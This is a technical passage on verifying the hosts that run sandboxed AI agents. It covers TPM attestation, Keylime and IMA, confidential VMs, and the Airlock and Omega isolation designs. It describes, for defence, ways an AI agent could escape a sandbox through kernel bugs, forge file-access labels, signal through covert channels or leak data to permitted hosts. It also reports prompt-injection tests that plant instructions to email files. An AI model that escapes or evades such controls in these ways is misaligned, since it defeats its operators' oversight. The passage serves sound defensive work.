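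A verifier can still use the log by replaying it, which means starting with empty registers, repeating every extension in the log, and comparing the results with the register values that the TPM signed. If they match, as openSUSE's *Remote Attestation with Keylime* explains, the hashes in the log are the ones that went into the registers. The verifier can then check the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel individually against a list of approved hashes. A successful replay authenticates the hashes but not the descriptions beside them. Before trusting the kernel arguments in the log, the verifier therefore has to hash the logged text and check that the result matches the logged hash.

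Comparing log entries also keeps the list of reference values short. Suppose the organisation that operates node B has approved 4 firmware versions, 3 bootloaders and 5 kernels, and that all three measurements go into one register. Each combination produces its own final value, so a verifier that compares only final values needs 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 reference values. A verifier that compares log entries needs 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. Approving a sixth kernel adds 12 values to the list of final values but only one to the list of log entries.

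Using separate registers for the components reduces the multiplication but does not remove it, because a register such as 8 combines every GRUB command with the kernel's arguments. The drawback of comparing entries is that it accepts all 60 combinations, including untested ones. If a kernel is unsafe with a particular firmware version, the organisation has to add a rule that excludes the pair.

### Enrolling node B

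The signature on a quote is useful only if the verifier can check whose key made it. The TPM signs quotes with an attestation key (AK), but the key that the manufacturer installs and usually certifies is a different one, the endorsement key (EK). To limit the EK's exposure, the TPM uses it only to decrypt messages during enrolment. Enrolment therefore has to establish that the AK belongs to the same chip as a genuine EK.

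Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016), in *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, the paper that introduced Keylime, give a protocol for this:

1. Node B sends its identifier, its public EK and its public AK to a service called the registrar.
2. The registrar checks that the EK comes from a TPM manufacturer. It then creates a temporary secret and encrypts it, together with a hash of the public AK, so that only the holder of the private EK can decrypt it.
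3. Node B passes the message to its TPM. The TPM releases the secret only if it holds both the private EK and the private AK that matches the hash.
4. Node B uses the secret to compute an authentication code over its identifier, and returns the code. The registrar then marks the AK as valid.

The protocol ties the AK to a genuine chip but does not show which computer contains the chip. The standard's designers deliberately left information about the surrounding machine out of the EK certificate. According to Keylime's documentation, its services do not check a node's identity by default either, and the software on the node can report any identifier.

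The organisation therefore needs its own record that connects node B to a key. The simplest is an inventory where someone records B's name beside its EK while installing the machine. Some manufacturers supply a device identity certificate that contains the machine's serial number, and the organisation can bind the AK to that instead.

If node B were a rented virtual machine, its TPM would probably be a program run by the cloud provider. No certification programme covers virtual TPMs, so a customer would usually have only the provider's word that this one follows the specification.

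### The quote and the verifier's checks

When the scheduler needs the state of node B, the verifier sends B a nonce and a list of registers. B's TPM returns a signed structure with the fields below. *TPM2 Quote*, a technical note from Broken by Design, lists them by their official names.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `magic` and `type` | Marks of a structure that the TPM itself produced, and of a quote in particular |
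| `signer` | The name of the AK |
| `extraData` | Data from whoever requested the quote, which is where the nonce goes |
| `clockInfo` | The TPM's clock, and counts of its resets and restarts |
| `firmwareVersion` | The version of the TPM's own firmware |
| `pcrSelect` | The registers that the quote covers |
| `pcrDigest` | One hash over the values of those registers |

The quote does not contain the log or any names of software. Node B sends the log alongside it, and the verifier works through five checks in this order:

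1. Enrolment. The AK must be the one on record for node B, and the record must lead back to a genuine TPM. Otherwise the verifier could not know whose signature it was checking.
2. Signature. The AK must have signed exactly this structure.
3. Nonce. `extraData` must equal the number that the verifier has just sent.
4. Replay. The log must reproduce the register values behind `pcrDigest`. The verifier also checks that `pcrSelect` includes every register it asked for, since a quote that omits register 8 has a valid signature but reveals nothing about the kernel's arguments.
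5. Comparison. Each log entry must match a reference value, and every entry that the policy requires must be present.

The comparison with approved hashes has to come last because an intruder can write those hashes into a log, and only the replay checks the log against the TPM.

Some installations skip the comparison. Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* explains that the default boot policy, `accept-all`, replays the log without trying to match its contents. Under that policy, the intruder's kernel arguments from the worked example would pass as long as the log recorded them accurately. An owner who sees that node B "passed attestation" should therefore ask which policy the verifier applied.

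A programming error can defeat the nonce check. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420* describes a flaw in one of Keylime's two modes, in which the verifier used the same nonce every time, so a quote taken before a compromise could still pass afterward. OSV's vulnerability notice *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (May 2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

### Files loaded after boot

The boot log ends at about the point where the kernel takes over, but much of what confines run R starts later. The hypervisor, the egress proxy and the supervisor are ordinary programs on node B's disk, and the guest kernel that run R will use is also just a file to the host.

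Linux can add such files to the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). The kernel documentation, *ima policy* (2008), says that IMA keeps a list of hashes of executables and other sensitive files that the running system has loaded. Before the kernel runs or opens a file that its IMA policy covers, it hashes the file, adds an entry to the list and extends register 10. The verifier replays the IMA list against register 10, as it does with the boot log. It has to check the boot log first because the kernel writes the IMA list, and an unapproved kernel could write anything there.

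IMA measures the files that its policy specifies. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested a policy that measured every file that any user executed and every file that the administrator account read. On node B, such a policy would cover the proxy program, but it would cover the proxy's list of permitted hosts only if the proxy read that list as administrator. Many services run under less privileged accounts, and the policy then needs an additional rule for their configuration files.

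IMA suits node B better than node A. On node A, the agent's programs run on the host's kernel, so a program that a coding agent just compiled can appear in the host's IMA list with a hash that nobody approved. The verifier would then either reject the node during normal work or ignore the directories where agents write. On node B, the guest kernel handles the agent's files, so the host's list covers only the host's own software.

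An IMA list is also incomplete. In a February 2025 message to the Linux integrity developers, Nicholas Wang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign described problems he and his colleagues had found while experimenting with IMA and Keylime. IMA normally records an unchanged file once per boot, so using the file again adds no entry. When someone runs a script by passing it to an interpreter, IMA may record the interpreter but not the script. Wang doubted that changes outside the kernel could fully solve either problem. A verifier can therefore treat an unapproved hash as a warning, but a lack of new entries does not show that nothing new has run.

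### Keylime's design and threat model

Keylime is an open-source infrastructure project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes its four components. The agent, a small service on the node rather than an AI agent, collects quotes and logs. The registrar enrols the keys. The verifier can keep requesting quotes after admission for as long as the node is in use, and it sends out a revocation notice when a node fails attestation. The tenant is a command-line tool that administrators use to add nodes and set their policies.

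Keylime's documentation assumes an attacker who controls the network, the node's files and memory, and the channel between the Keylime agent and the TPM. The attacker succeeds by making the verifier report the wrong outcome for a node. That includes making it report a failure for a healthy node, since other systems may respond by taking the node out of service.

Keylime assumes, however, that the attacker does not control the verifier, the registrar, the tenant or any component that takes or certifies measurements, which for IMA includes the kernel. Its guarantees for IMA therefore do not cover an AI agent that escapes its sandbox through a kernel bug and rewrites the running kernel, although the boot measurements remain correct. Sasaki and colleagues, whose design also uses IMA, explicitly assume that the attacker cannot modify the kernel after boot. This is a large assumption for node A,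 whose kernel the agent can reach directly, but a more plausible one for node B.

The documentation also excludes badly written policies, configuration mistakes, and changes to the TPM or the hardware that loads the firmware. Lacko and Švenda cite earlier work in which attackers with physical access reset a TPM and fed it invented measurements. Such attacks matter mainly where the owner of a run distrusts the operator, as on node C.

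### Speed and false alarms

Most of the delay in Schear and colleagues' measurements came from the TPM. On their test server, the chip took 725 milliseconds on average to create a quote, while checking one took 4.64 milliseconds. Keylime could detect a violation in 781 milliseconds with the physical TPM and in as little as 110 milliseconds with a virtual one. A single verifier checked up to 2,500 quotes a second when simulated nodes answered without any TPM delay. With 250 nodes, the rate fell with distance, from 937 quotes a second at a network round trip of 4 milliseconds to 208 at 100 milliseconds. Even the slower rate would allow a check of every node about every 1.2 seconds.

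These figures date from 2016, and the software has changed a good deal since. In the 2019 bare-metal study, detecting a script that was not on the approved list took less than one second. The study also found no noticeable slowdown from IMA while compiling a Linux kernel, which opens and runs very many files. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which presents a rival system for checking players' machines in online games, reports slower times for Keylime, about 12 seconds for a node's first attestation and under 3 seconds for later ones. Even those times would suit run R, because node B can do the slow first attestation when it joins the fleet, and 3 seconds at placement is less than 0.2% of a 30-minute run.

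False alarms are a bigger problem than delay, and there is less data on them. Sasaki and colleagues report that in Ruffin and colleagues' experiments with Keylime and IMA, unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The experiments also revealed five weaknesses that an attacker could use to avoid detection by IMA. According to Sasaki and colleagues, regenerating policies as the software changes reduces both problems, but verification still depends on continuous monitoring. They do not give a false-alarm rate, and a rate from one fleet would transfer poorly to another because it depends mainly on how often the software changes and who updates the reference values first.

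Random variation between boots seems to matter less. Lacko and Švenda booted each of several Linux systems 1,000 times in virtual machines and reported no changes in the order or values of the measurements. Physical servers have more varied firmware and may behave less regularly, but the result suggests that false alarms come mostly from people changing the software.

### Keeping reference values current

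The quickest way to get reference values is to copy them from a working machine. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* explains how to generate a policy from a machine's current boot log. Red Hat warns that any change to the boot process, including a kernel or system update, will then make the machine fail attestation. Copying would also approve any change that an intruder had already made to node B's kernel arguments.

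Deriving the values from the software's source avoids this. The `keylime-policy` tool can build lists of approved files from a package repository or filesystem image as well as from a running machine, according to ManKier's copy of its manual page, *keylime-policy*. For firmware, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines files in which a manufacturer can publish the expected measurements.

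The order of an update then matters. The organisation hashes the new kernel in its repository and adds the hash to the approved list before any node installs the kernel. It keeps the old hash until the last node has rebooted, because a node keeps running the old kernel until it restarts. It then removes the old hash. Otherwise, an intruder could reinstall the old kernel, with its known bugs, and node B would still pass.

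Updates can also move a measurement to a different register. Lacko and Švenda traced this in systemd, the program that starts services on most major Linux distributions, by intercepting every message between a virtual machine and its software TPM. They examined versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. Systemd's bootloader recorded the kernel's arguments in register 8 up to version 250, and in register 12 from version 251. The documentation did not mention this measurement until version 248, in 2021, although the bootloader had been able to make it since 2016.

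Suppose node B used systemd's bootloader and its verifier had a rule that any kernel arguments in register 8 must match the approved text. After upgrading to version 251, register 8 would have no such entry, so the rule would pass whatever the arguments were. A rule that requires the entry to exist would fail instead, and someone would find out about the change.

Register use varied across the systems in the study. One system was Fedora 43 with a unified kernel image, a single file that bundles the kernel with its startup files and arguments. Lacko and Švenda expected, from systemd's documentation, to find the arguments measured in register 12, but that measurement was absent. They conclude that each kind of system needs its own analysis, which is a good reason to use few different host images in a fleet of agent hosts.

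### How failures show

If nothing on node B measures a setting, the evidence will not show that the setting is wrong. The proxy's list of permitted hosts might be in a file that the IMA policy omits, or in a database that the proxy reads over the network. Someone could then add a third host to the list, and every later quote would still pass all five checks. Lacko and Švenda's tool has the same limit, because an unmeasured component causes no mismatch between the log and the registers. The organisation can look for such gaps on a spare machine by changing one harmless character in each file that confines the agent and checking that the evidence changes. A probe test from inside the sandbox may also reveal the third host.

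If a host is updated before the reference list is, the signature, nonce and log replay checks still pass, but one or more log entries have hashes that aren't on the list. The update is the likely cause if forty nodes fail on the same kernel hash an hour after it was scheduled, but a failure on node B alone could mean an intruder. In both cases, the safe remedy is to look for the unknown hash among the packages the organisation meant to install. Regenerating the list from the failing node would clear the alarm, but it would also approve any file an intruder had added.

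A log fails to replay when the quote's signature is valid but the register values recalculated from the log differ from the signed ones. Someone may have edited the log to hide an entry, but a more ordinary explanation is that the verifier received only part of the record. Lacko and Švenda found that IMA and some systemd services extend registers without writing to the main boot log. IMA has its own log file, and systemd has used another since version 255. A verifier that receives only the boot log cannot reproduce register 10, or registers 11 and 15 on systems where the systemd services use them. According to the documentation of Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, a register that cannot be reconstructed does not necessarily indicate a firmware problem, because programs that start later also add measurements. A mismatch only in register 11 suggests a missing file, while a mismatch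 in register 4 on a host whose log replayed correctly yesterday needs investigation.

A valid quote can also come from the wrong machine. If node A answers a request meant for node B, the signature, nonce and replay checks can all pass, and so can the comparison if both hosts run approved software. Only the enrolment check catches the substitution, because the AK that signed the quote is not the one on record for B. If that record is wrong, the quote won't show it. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Keylime's registrar that allowed an attacker with a different TPM to take over an enrolled node's identity.

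Much therefore depends on the registrar. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) acknowledged that Keylime had no way to prove that the registrar was reliable, and that a compromised registrar undermines every attestation that relies on a false enrolment. It proposed writing each enrolment to a tamper-resistant public ledger, so that users could at least identify afterwards which results to discard. For node B, the organisation can compare the registrar's entry with the EK that its own staff recorded at installation. A correct entry still does not prove that run R will execute on the machine that produced the quote, because a node can relay the verifier's request to another node. The scheduler has to address this when it admits the run.

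## Evidence from confidential virtual machines and GPUs

The TPM on node B helps expose an intruder, but for node C the owner of run R also wants evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's software. Confidential VMs can supply it because the processor takes and signs the measurements, which cover one virtual machine instead of the whole host.

Intel implements confidential VMs with TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD does so with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Both encrypt the VM's memory and stop the host's software from altering it, but the hypervisor still allocates the memory and decides when the VM runs. According to Intel, TDX lets a workload exclude the cloud platform's firmware, software, devices and operators from its trusted computing base (TCB). The workload must still trust the processor, the processor's own firmware and the software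 in the VM. Intel claims protection from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks", so TDX may not stop an operator with physical access to the machine.

### Fields of the quote

On an AMD machine, a security processor beside the main cores signs the quote. On an Intel machine, the processor produces a report and a protected program, the Quoting Enclave, signs it. The two quotes have different field names but contain much the same information:

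| Information | TDX | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | `MRTD` | `MEASUREMENT` |
| Software measured later | `RTMR0` to `RTMR3` | No equivalent |
| Configuration digest from the host | `MRCONFIGID`, 48 bytes | `HOST_DATA`, 32 bytes |
| Data from software inside the VM | `REPORTDATA`, 64 bytes | `REPORT_DATA`, 64 bytes |
| Debugging on or off | A bit in the VM's attributes | A bit in the guest policy |
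| Firmware version | `TEE_TCB_SVN` | `REPORTED_TCB`, `LAUNCH_TCB` |

The launch measurement is a hash of what the host loads into the VM's memory before the VM starts. How much software that includes depends on how the VM boots. For Contrast, a product that runs containers in confidential VMs, the measurement covers the kernel, its initial filesystem and its arguments, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. If the host loads only firmware, which then starts a kernel from disk, the measurement covers only the firmware.

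TDX has four further registers that software in the VM can extend but not rewrite, like those of a TPM. Phala, a company that hosts confidential VMs, uses the first three for the operating system's boot chain and the fourth for the application. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so a VM that has to measure software loaded after launch needs a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM has to run inside the confidential VM, because otherwise the host could forge its contents.

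The host can set the configuration digest to any value when it starts the VM. The digest becomes useful once software inside the VM checks an actual document against it, as Confidential Containers does.

The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft on reporting these fields, explains that the caller-supplied data can hold a nonce, a public key or a hash of something longer. Contrast fills it with a single hash of the verifier's nonce and the VM's public key. If a scheduler then opens an encrypted connection under that key, the connection must end inside the VM that produced the quote. The operator of node C can still forward the request to another machine, but the scheduler's connection would end on that machine too.

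If debugging is on, the host can read and change the VM's memory, but the launch measurement is the same as when debugging is off. A verifier that compares measurements and ignores the debug bit could therefore approve a VM that gives the operator full access.

AMD tracks the versions of the security processor's bootloader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the processor's microcode. According to enclaive, a vendor of confidential-computing software, the chip derives its signing key from the version in `REPORTED_TCB`, which ties each signature to a firmware version. `LAUNCH_TCB` holds the version in place when the VM started, which Edgeless Systems describes as the lowest the VM has ever run on. The difference matters if the operator updates the firmware while the VM is running, because an attacker may have exploited the old version before the update.

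### The verifier's checks

A verifier for node C would make seven checks:

1. Signature. A chain of certificates must lead from the signing key to Intel's or AMD's root key.
2. Revocation. None of those certificates may appear on the manufacturer's revocation lists.
3. Firmware status. The versions in the quote must meet the verifier's minimum, which normally follows the manufacturer's notices about vulnerable versions.
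4. Debugging. The debug bit must be off.
5. Freshness. The caller-supplied data must match the nonce that the verifier has just sent and the public key that the VM presented.
6. Measurements. The launch measurement must match a reference value. If the policy covers run-time registers, the verifier also replays their log.
7. Configuration. The host-supplied digest must be on the list of approved digests.

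The verifier needs current data from the manufacturer for the first three checks. In an Intel developer guide, the verifier receives certificates for the processor's key, revocation lists, a file on firmware versions, and the expected identity of the Quoting Enclave.

Intel leaves the choice of checks to whoever verifies the quote, and firmware status is the check most likely to need judgement. Suppose Intel fixes a flaw in TDX, and node C's next quote still has the old version number but passes every other check. The organisation can't install the update on node C as it could on its own machines, so it can only refuse the node or accept the old version for a limited time. The right choice depends on whether an operator or an agent could exploit the flaw.

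### How Confidential Containers binds a policy to the quote

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods inside confidential VMs, using the Kata software that also builds ordinary microVMs. A small service inside the VM, the Kata agent (unrelated to AI agents), starts containers at the host's request. Since the host may be hostile, the Kata agent needs a policy that lists the requests it may accept. An example policy in Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* allows one container image, identified by its hash, and rejects any host request to run another command in the container, with one harmless exception.

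Slides from a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, point out that VM images are generic whereas each workload has its own policy. The launch measurement therefore can't cover the policy. The project puts it in a separate configuration document, the init-data, and binds that document to the quote by its hash. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes the procedure for Contrast:

1. The owner generates the policy from the pod's definition, puts it in an init-data document and attaches the document to the pod. The owner must do this on a trusted machine.
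2. The host hashes the document and starts the VM with the hash in the configuration field.
3. A program in the VM hashes the document it received and compares the result with that field.
4. If the two match, the program passes the policy to the Kata agent, which checks all later requests against it. In Confidential Containers, a mismatch prevents the pod from starting.
5. The verifier checks that the hash in the signed quote is on the owner's list of permitted documents.

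The untrusted host performs the second step itself, but it gains nothing by cheating:

| What the host changes | How the change comes to light |
|---|---|
| The document | It no longer matches the configuration field, so the check inside the VM fails |
| The document and the field | The hash in the quote is not on the owner's list |
| The document and the program that checks it | The VM's measurements no longer match, provided that they cover the program |

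The hash covers the whole text of the document, including its format. According to the *Initdata Specification*, the same settings therefore have different hashes when written as JSON and as TOML, so the owner and the verifier have to agree on one format. The specification also warns that the host can read the document, so it should not contain secrets.

This policy limits the host but does very little to limit the AI agent. Once a container is running, its programs can start other programs and open network connections without going through the Kata agent. The specification's example policy also lets the host set the VM's network interfaces and routes. Binding the policy to the quote helps establish which software started on node C, but a separate component must enforce the limit of two hosts on port 443.

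If the owner put the egress proxy in the pod, some gaps in Contrast's checks would matter a great deal. Edgeless Systems acknowledges that the host can start a pod's containers in any order or leave some out. If the proxy had its own container, the host could start the agent without it, and the quote would look the same. Contrast also doesn't check the integrity of any volume except a container's root volume, so configuration files that Kubernetes mounts into the pod go unchecked. If the proxy's list of permitted addresses were mounted this way, the host could add a third address to it. The owner can avoid both problems by building the proxy and its list into the VM image, where the measurements can cover them, and by starting the proxy before any container.

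Confidential Containers describes another weakness, called an "evidence factory". By default, workloads with different container images can have identical measurements. If the project's interface for requesting quotes is enabled, one customer's workload could produce a quote that passes for another's. Including a value specific to the owner in the init-data, such as the public key of the owner's key service, can prevent this because it changes the digest in the quote.

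### Joining a GPU's evidence to the processor's

Run R needs no GPU, but a run that hosts its own model on the node usually does. Even with a confidential VM, an ordinary GPU would leave the model's weights and the agent's prompts in memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that prevents this, and the GPU produces its own signed evidence of its identity, its firmware and whether that mode is on.

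In Red Hat's design for physical servers (2026), a program detects each node's type of processor protection and any confidential GPUs, then publishes them as labels. The labels help a scheduler pick candidate nodes, but they come from software on the node, so they are no better as evidence than the inventory entry "sandboxed".

The verifier needs evidence from both chips and must also confirm that they are working together, because two valid quotes could come from a processor in one building and a GPU in another. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in Omega, a system for running agents in confidential VMs. Software in the VM verifies the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted channel to it using SPDM, a protocol that hardware devices use to authenticate each other and agree on keys. The GPU then rejects requests that arrive outside the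 channel, including any from the host.

When a user asks for a quote, software in the VM puts the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of a public key in the caller-supplied field. The user receives the processor's quote and the GPU's evidence, checks both, and confirms that the evidence matches the hash in the quote. A match shows that software in the VM linked that GPU to the quote. Whether the VM sends its work to that GPU depends on the software, so any claim about the GPU must also rely on the launch measurement and the VM's other measurements.

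*Crate kbs_types*, on Docs.rs, documents data types for services that release keys, including one that combines the evidence from all the protected devices in a client.

### Where the enforcing component sits

A quote from node C's confidential VM does not cover the traffic filter on the outside company's host, so the operator could delete every rule in that filter without changing any field of the quote.

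The owner could move the filter into the VM, where the measurements can cover it and the operator cannot reach it. But the agent runs there too. An agent that exploits a bug in the guest kernel controls everything the kernel enforces, which may include the packet filter, the mount policy and any Landlock rules. The quote would not reveal the takeover, because the processor measured the kernel beforehand.

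The proxy can run on the host on node B because the owner's organisation controls that host, but on node C the enforcing component must be out of reach of both the host and the agent.

### Airlock's second virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each agent's VM with a separate confidential VM, the "Airlock VM", which contains the enforcing component. The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), the Arm counterpart of TDX and SEV-SNP.

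The agent's VM has no network card or disk that it can use independently. It has one device for sockets and one for files, and the Airlock VM serves both through memory that the two VMs share and the host cannot read. If a program in run R tried to connect to a permitted host, the connection would go through these steps:

1. A small program in the agent's VM, the broker, intercepts the call and forwards it to the Airlock VM.
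2. A supervisor there, which the researchers adapted from NVIDIA's OpenShell, compares the destination and the HTTP method with the policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock VM's own network interface and relays the data.
4. If the request contains a placeholder credential for an approved destination, the supervisor replaces it with the real one, which never enters the agent's VM.

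An agent that takes over its own kernel can delete the broker, but its VM still has no other route to the network. The agent can send the supervisor any request, and the supervisor applies the same policy to each.

File access works much the same way. The Airlock VM holds the agent VM's entire filesystem and checks every request that reaches it against a list of paths. These checks also apply to processes that Landlock rules inside the agent's sandbox would miss.

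The file limits may be weaker after a takeover because the agent's kernel fills in the user number on each request. Airlock's built-in rules cover administrator processes and set the outer limits for the sandbox's user. The owner's file policy narrows only that user's access. A kernel under the agent's control could presumably label its requests as the administrator's and so face only the built-in rules. To keep run R's repository read-only even then, the owner would have to write that limit into the built-in rules.

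The verifier must also know which agent's VM a given Airlock VM guards. Each VM therefore has a policy that identifies the other by its launch measurement. An extended version of CCA's trusted firmware checks that the two policies agree and match the actual measurements. It then reserves the shared memory for the pair and removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards, and the firmware adds the Airlock VM's policy to one of that VM's run-time registers. A verifier can therefore use the Airlock VM's quote to establish what software that VM runs, which VM it is tied to, and that the agent's VM shares no memory with the host.

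### Airlock's threat model and exclusions

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent already controls its VM's kernel and that the host's software may be helping it. They trust the hardware, the platform's firmware with their additions, and everything in the Airlock VM. That VM contains a full Linux kernel as well as the supervisor, policy engines, device software and audit service, so the TCB is still large. The agent can reach it only through two narrow interfaces, which is an improvement, but a bug in the code that handles the agent's file or socket requests would still defeat the limits.

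If the agent broke into the Airlock VM as well, its past actions would remain on record. A service in that VM logs each file access and connection, then copies the records to an external append-only ledger. A new HTTPS connection waits until its record is in the ledger. The service copies file-access records about every two seconds, so an intruder could suppress only the last few seconds of them.

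The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service, or misuse of permitted services, such as sending the repository's contents to a permitted host. Some covert channels also remain. The agent's VM still hands control to the host when it reads certain device registers, and an agent working with the host could encode data in the values or timing of those reads. Files on disk need separate protection against an operator who restores an older copy.

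### What Airlock's evaluation measured

No processor with CCA was on sale when the researchers built Airlock. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates CCA in software, so the timings are approximate. They expect lower overhead on real hardware, mainly because device interrupts should pass through the host less often.

For the main test, an agent called OpenClaw performed 12 benchmark tasks six times each, with OpenShell either in a single confidential VM or split between two. The table gives the means without the outside ledger:

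| Measurement | One confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Local processing per model step | 1.54 s | 1.97 s | +28% |

The whole task slowed by only 7% because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. That figure is the least reliable of the three, because the agent took different numbers of steps from run to run. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, but the agent took fewer steps in them. Local processing per step is a better guide to the overhead of the second VM. Turning on the ledger added 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection and brought the mean task time to 95.0 seconds. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

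Bulk transfers between the two VMs slowed the most, with throughput 51–70% lower than between two processes in one VM. Short messages were slightly faster. The paper's abstract reports a filesystem performance loss of under 15%, but that figure excludes writes that a program forces to disk immediately. For small forced writes, throughput fell by 35% and the median delay was 2.5 times as long. Databases make many such writes, so a coding agent that runs a project's database tests might slow down noticeably.

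All these tests measure speed. The case for Airlock's security is based on an analysis of its design, which is weaker evidence than a serious attempt to break out would provide.

Node C could not run Airlock today if it used TDX or SEV-SNP. Abdollahi and colleagues leave the TDX and SEV-SNP versions to future work and say that these versions would need cooperation from Intel and AMD. They consider SEV-SNP the harder of the two and suggest an alternative in which the enforcing component runs at a higher privilege level inside the agent's own confidential VM.

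### Omega's privilege levels

Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, has such a design. SEV-SNP can divide one VM into privilege levels and record which levels may use each page of memory. Omega puts a small monitor at the highest level. The middle level holds a platform layer, which handles storage, the network and the GPU, and an orchestrator, which applies the policies. The agents run at the lowest level, several to a VM, and have no direct access to the network or to devices. An agent has to send the orchestrator a request before it can call a tool or another agent.

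The processor measures the monitor at launch. The monitor contains a virtual TPM, which measures the firmware and the platform as they load, and the boot stops if a measurement doesn't match its reference value. A user verifies these measurements once. For each request, Omega returns a shorter report on the agent's code, the model, the input, the policy and the result, and reuses any measurements it has already made.

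Bodea and colleagues' threat model includes a hostile cloud operator, agents that attack their neighbours, and malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. It excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. They also assume that a validated component behaves as its measurement implies, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise. Airlock instead assumes that the agent's VM may be compromised. A flaw in the shared platform could also expose every agent in the VM, whereas each Airlock VM serves one agent's VM.

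Omega's main advantage is that it can fit more agents on the same hardware. Starting an agent was about 181 times faster than starting a confidential VM for it, and used about a tenth of the memory. On a benchmark of web tasks, each turn took 5–20% less time than with one confidential VM per agent, but 36% more than with containers and an unprotected GPU. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, and Omega can cache most of these results.

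In the security test, Bodea and colleagues planted malicious instructions in an agent's context, for example to email a file's contents to a stranger. The five kinds of attack succeeded in 90–100% of cases without a policy and in none with one, although blocking one kind relied on a person refusing to approve the action. The policies only partly restored the agents' usefulness. The best of three models made the correct tool call 99% of the time normally, 71.2% with the malicious instructions present, and 81% once a policy was also in force.

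These results show that the policy engine makes the right decisions about tool calls. The prototype did not yet use the privilege levels and ran without the measured boot, so the results do not establish whether an agent can reach the engine. Bodea and colleagues instead timed the switch between levels and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. They also proved properties of the attestation protocol with an automated tool, but the proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's own attestation works.

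Run R would also need a different kind of policy. Omega's rules apply to named tools, their arguments and messages between agents, whereas run R's network limit applies to every connection any program makes. A script in the repository could not open its own connection in Omega, which is safe but may stop the run from doing its work. The owner would have to provide each permitted use of the two hosts as a tool, or add a proxy to the platform layer and have it measured with the rest.

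## Turning measurements into a claim for each dimension

Once a verifier has checked the evidence from nodes B and C, it has a reliable record of the software that each node started. The owner of run R needs to know something different, such as whether the agent can connect to a third host. Five statements link the record to that claim. For the egress proxy on node B, they are:

1. Identity. The enforcing component matches a reference value. The program running as the proxy is the approved release.
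2. Effect. The component, configured as it is, enforces the limit. Given a list of two hosts on port 443, the proxy refuses every other connection.
3. Configuration. The evidence includes a measurement of the configuration in force. The list that the proxy is using is the one whose hash the verifier checked.
4. Coverage. Every path in the dimension passes through the component. The microVM has no other route to the network.
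5. Binding. The configuration applies to this run. The proxy applies that list to run R's microVM and not to some other run's.

The evidence supports the claim only if all five are true, and each can fail while the other four hold.

| Statement | How it could fail on node B | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An intruder has replaced the proxy program | A quote, with its log |
| Effect | The proxy compares only the end of a host name, so a lookalike name passes | Code review and testing |
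| Configuration | Someone started the proxy with an option that names a different list | A quote, if review shows that the proxy uses only the measured list |
| Coverage | The microVM has a second network interface | Design, which tests and measurements of the network settings can check |
| Binding | The supervisor gave run R's microVM another run's list | Design, or a quote that contains a value specific to the run |

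A quote cannot establish effect, so somebody has to read the code or test it. If the organisation reviews one release of the proxy, the result applies to every node whose evidence shows the same hash and settings, so 500 matching nodes need 500 quotes but only one review.

Some coverage failures are hard to see in a list of hashes. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a guide for developers, notes that a process under Landlock keeps access to any file it opened before the restrictions took effect. The guide also cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, which could give a container access to the host's filesystem through a leaked file handle. In both cases, the verifier could find the right kernel and rules while the agent could still read a file the rules forbid.

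Binding is harder on node B than on node C. On node B, the TPM's quote covers the whole host, which may run a dozen microVMs, and nothing in the quote refers to run R. The verifier can check the supervisor's hash, and a reviewer can confirm that this supervisor gives each microVM its own list, but the link to run R depends on that code. On node C, the quote covers a single VM, and its configuration digest can cover a document that the owner wrote for run R. AEGIS, the system described in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), makes the link through the scheduler instead. It signs an agent's constraints and ties them to the agent's job number in Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive set.

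### Three proposals from 2004

As soon as researchers began to attest ordinary operating systems, they recognised that a program's hash does not show how the program behaves. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) extended measurement from the bootloader to the programs that run afterwards. Their changes to the Linux kernel, about 4,000 lines, made it hash each program and library before running it, as Linux's IMA does today. One researcher's workstation accumulated no more than 500 measurements and a typical web server about 250, few enough for a verifier to recognise them all. In a test, they attacked a machine with a rootkit, a set of tools for hiding an intrusion. The measurement list gained an entry for a replaced logging program, whose hash differed from the original's.

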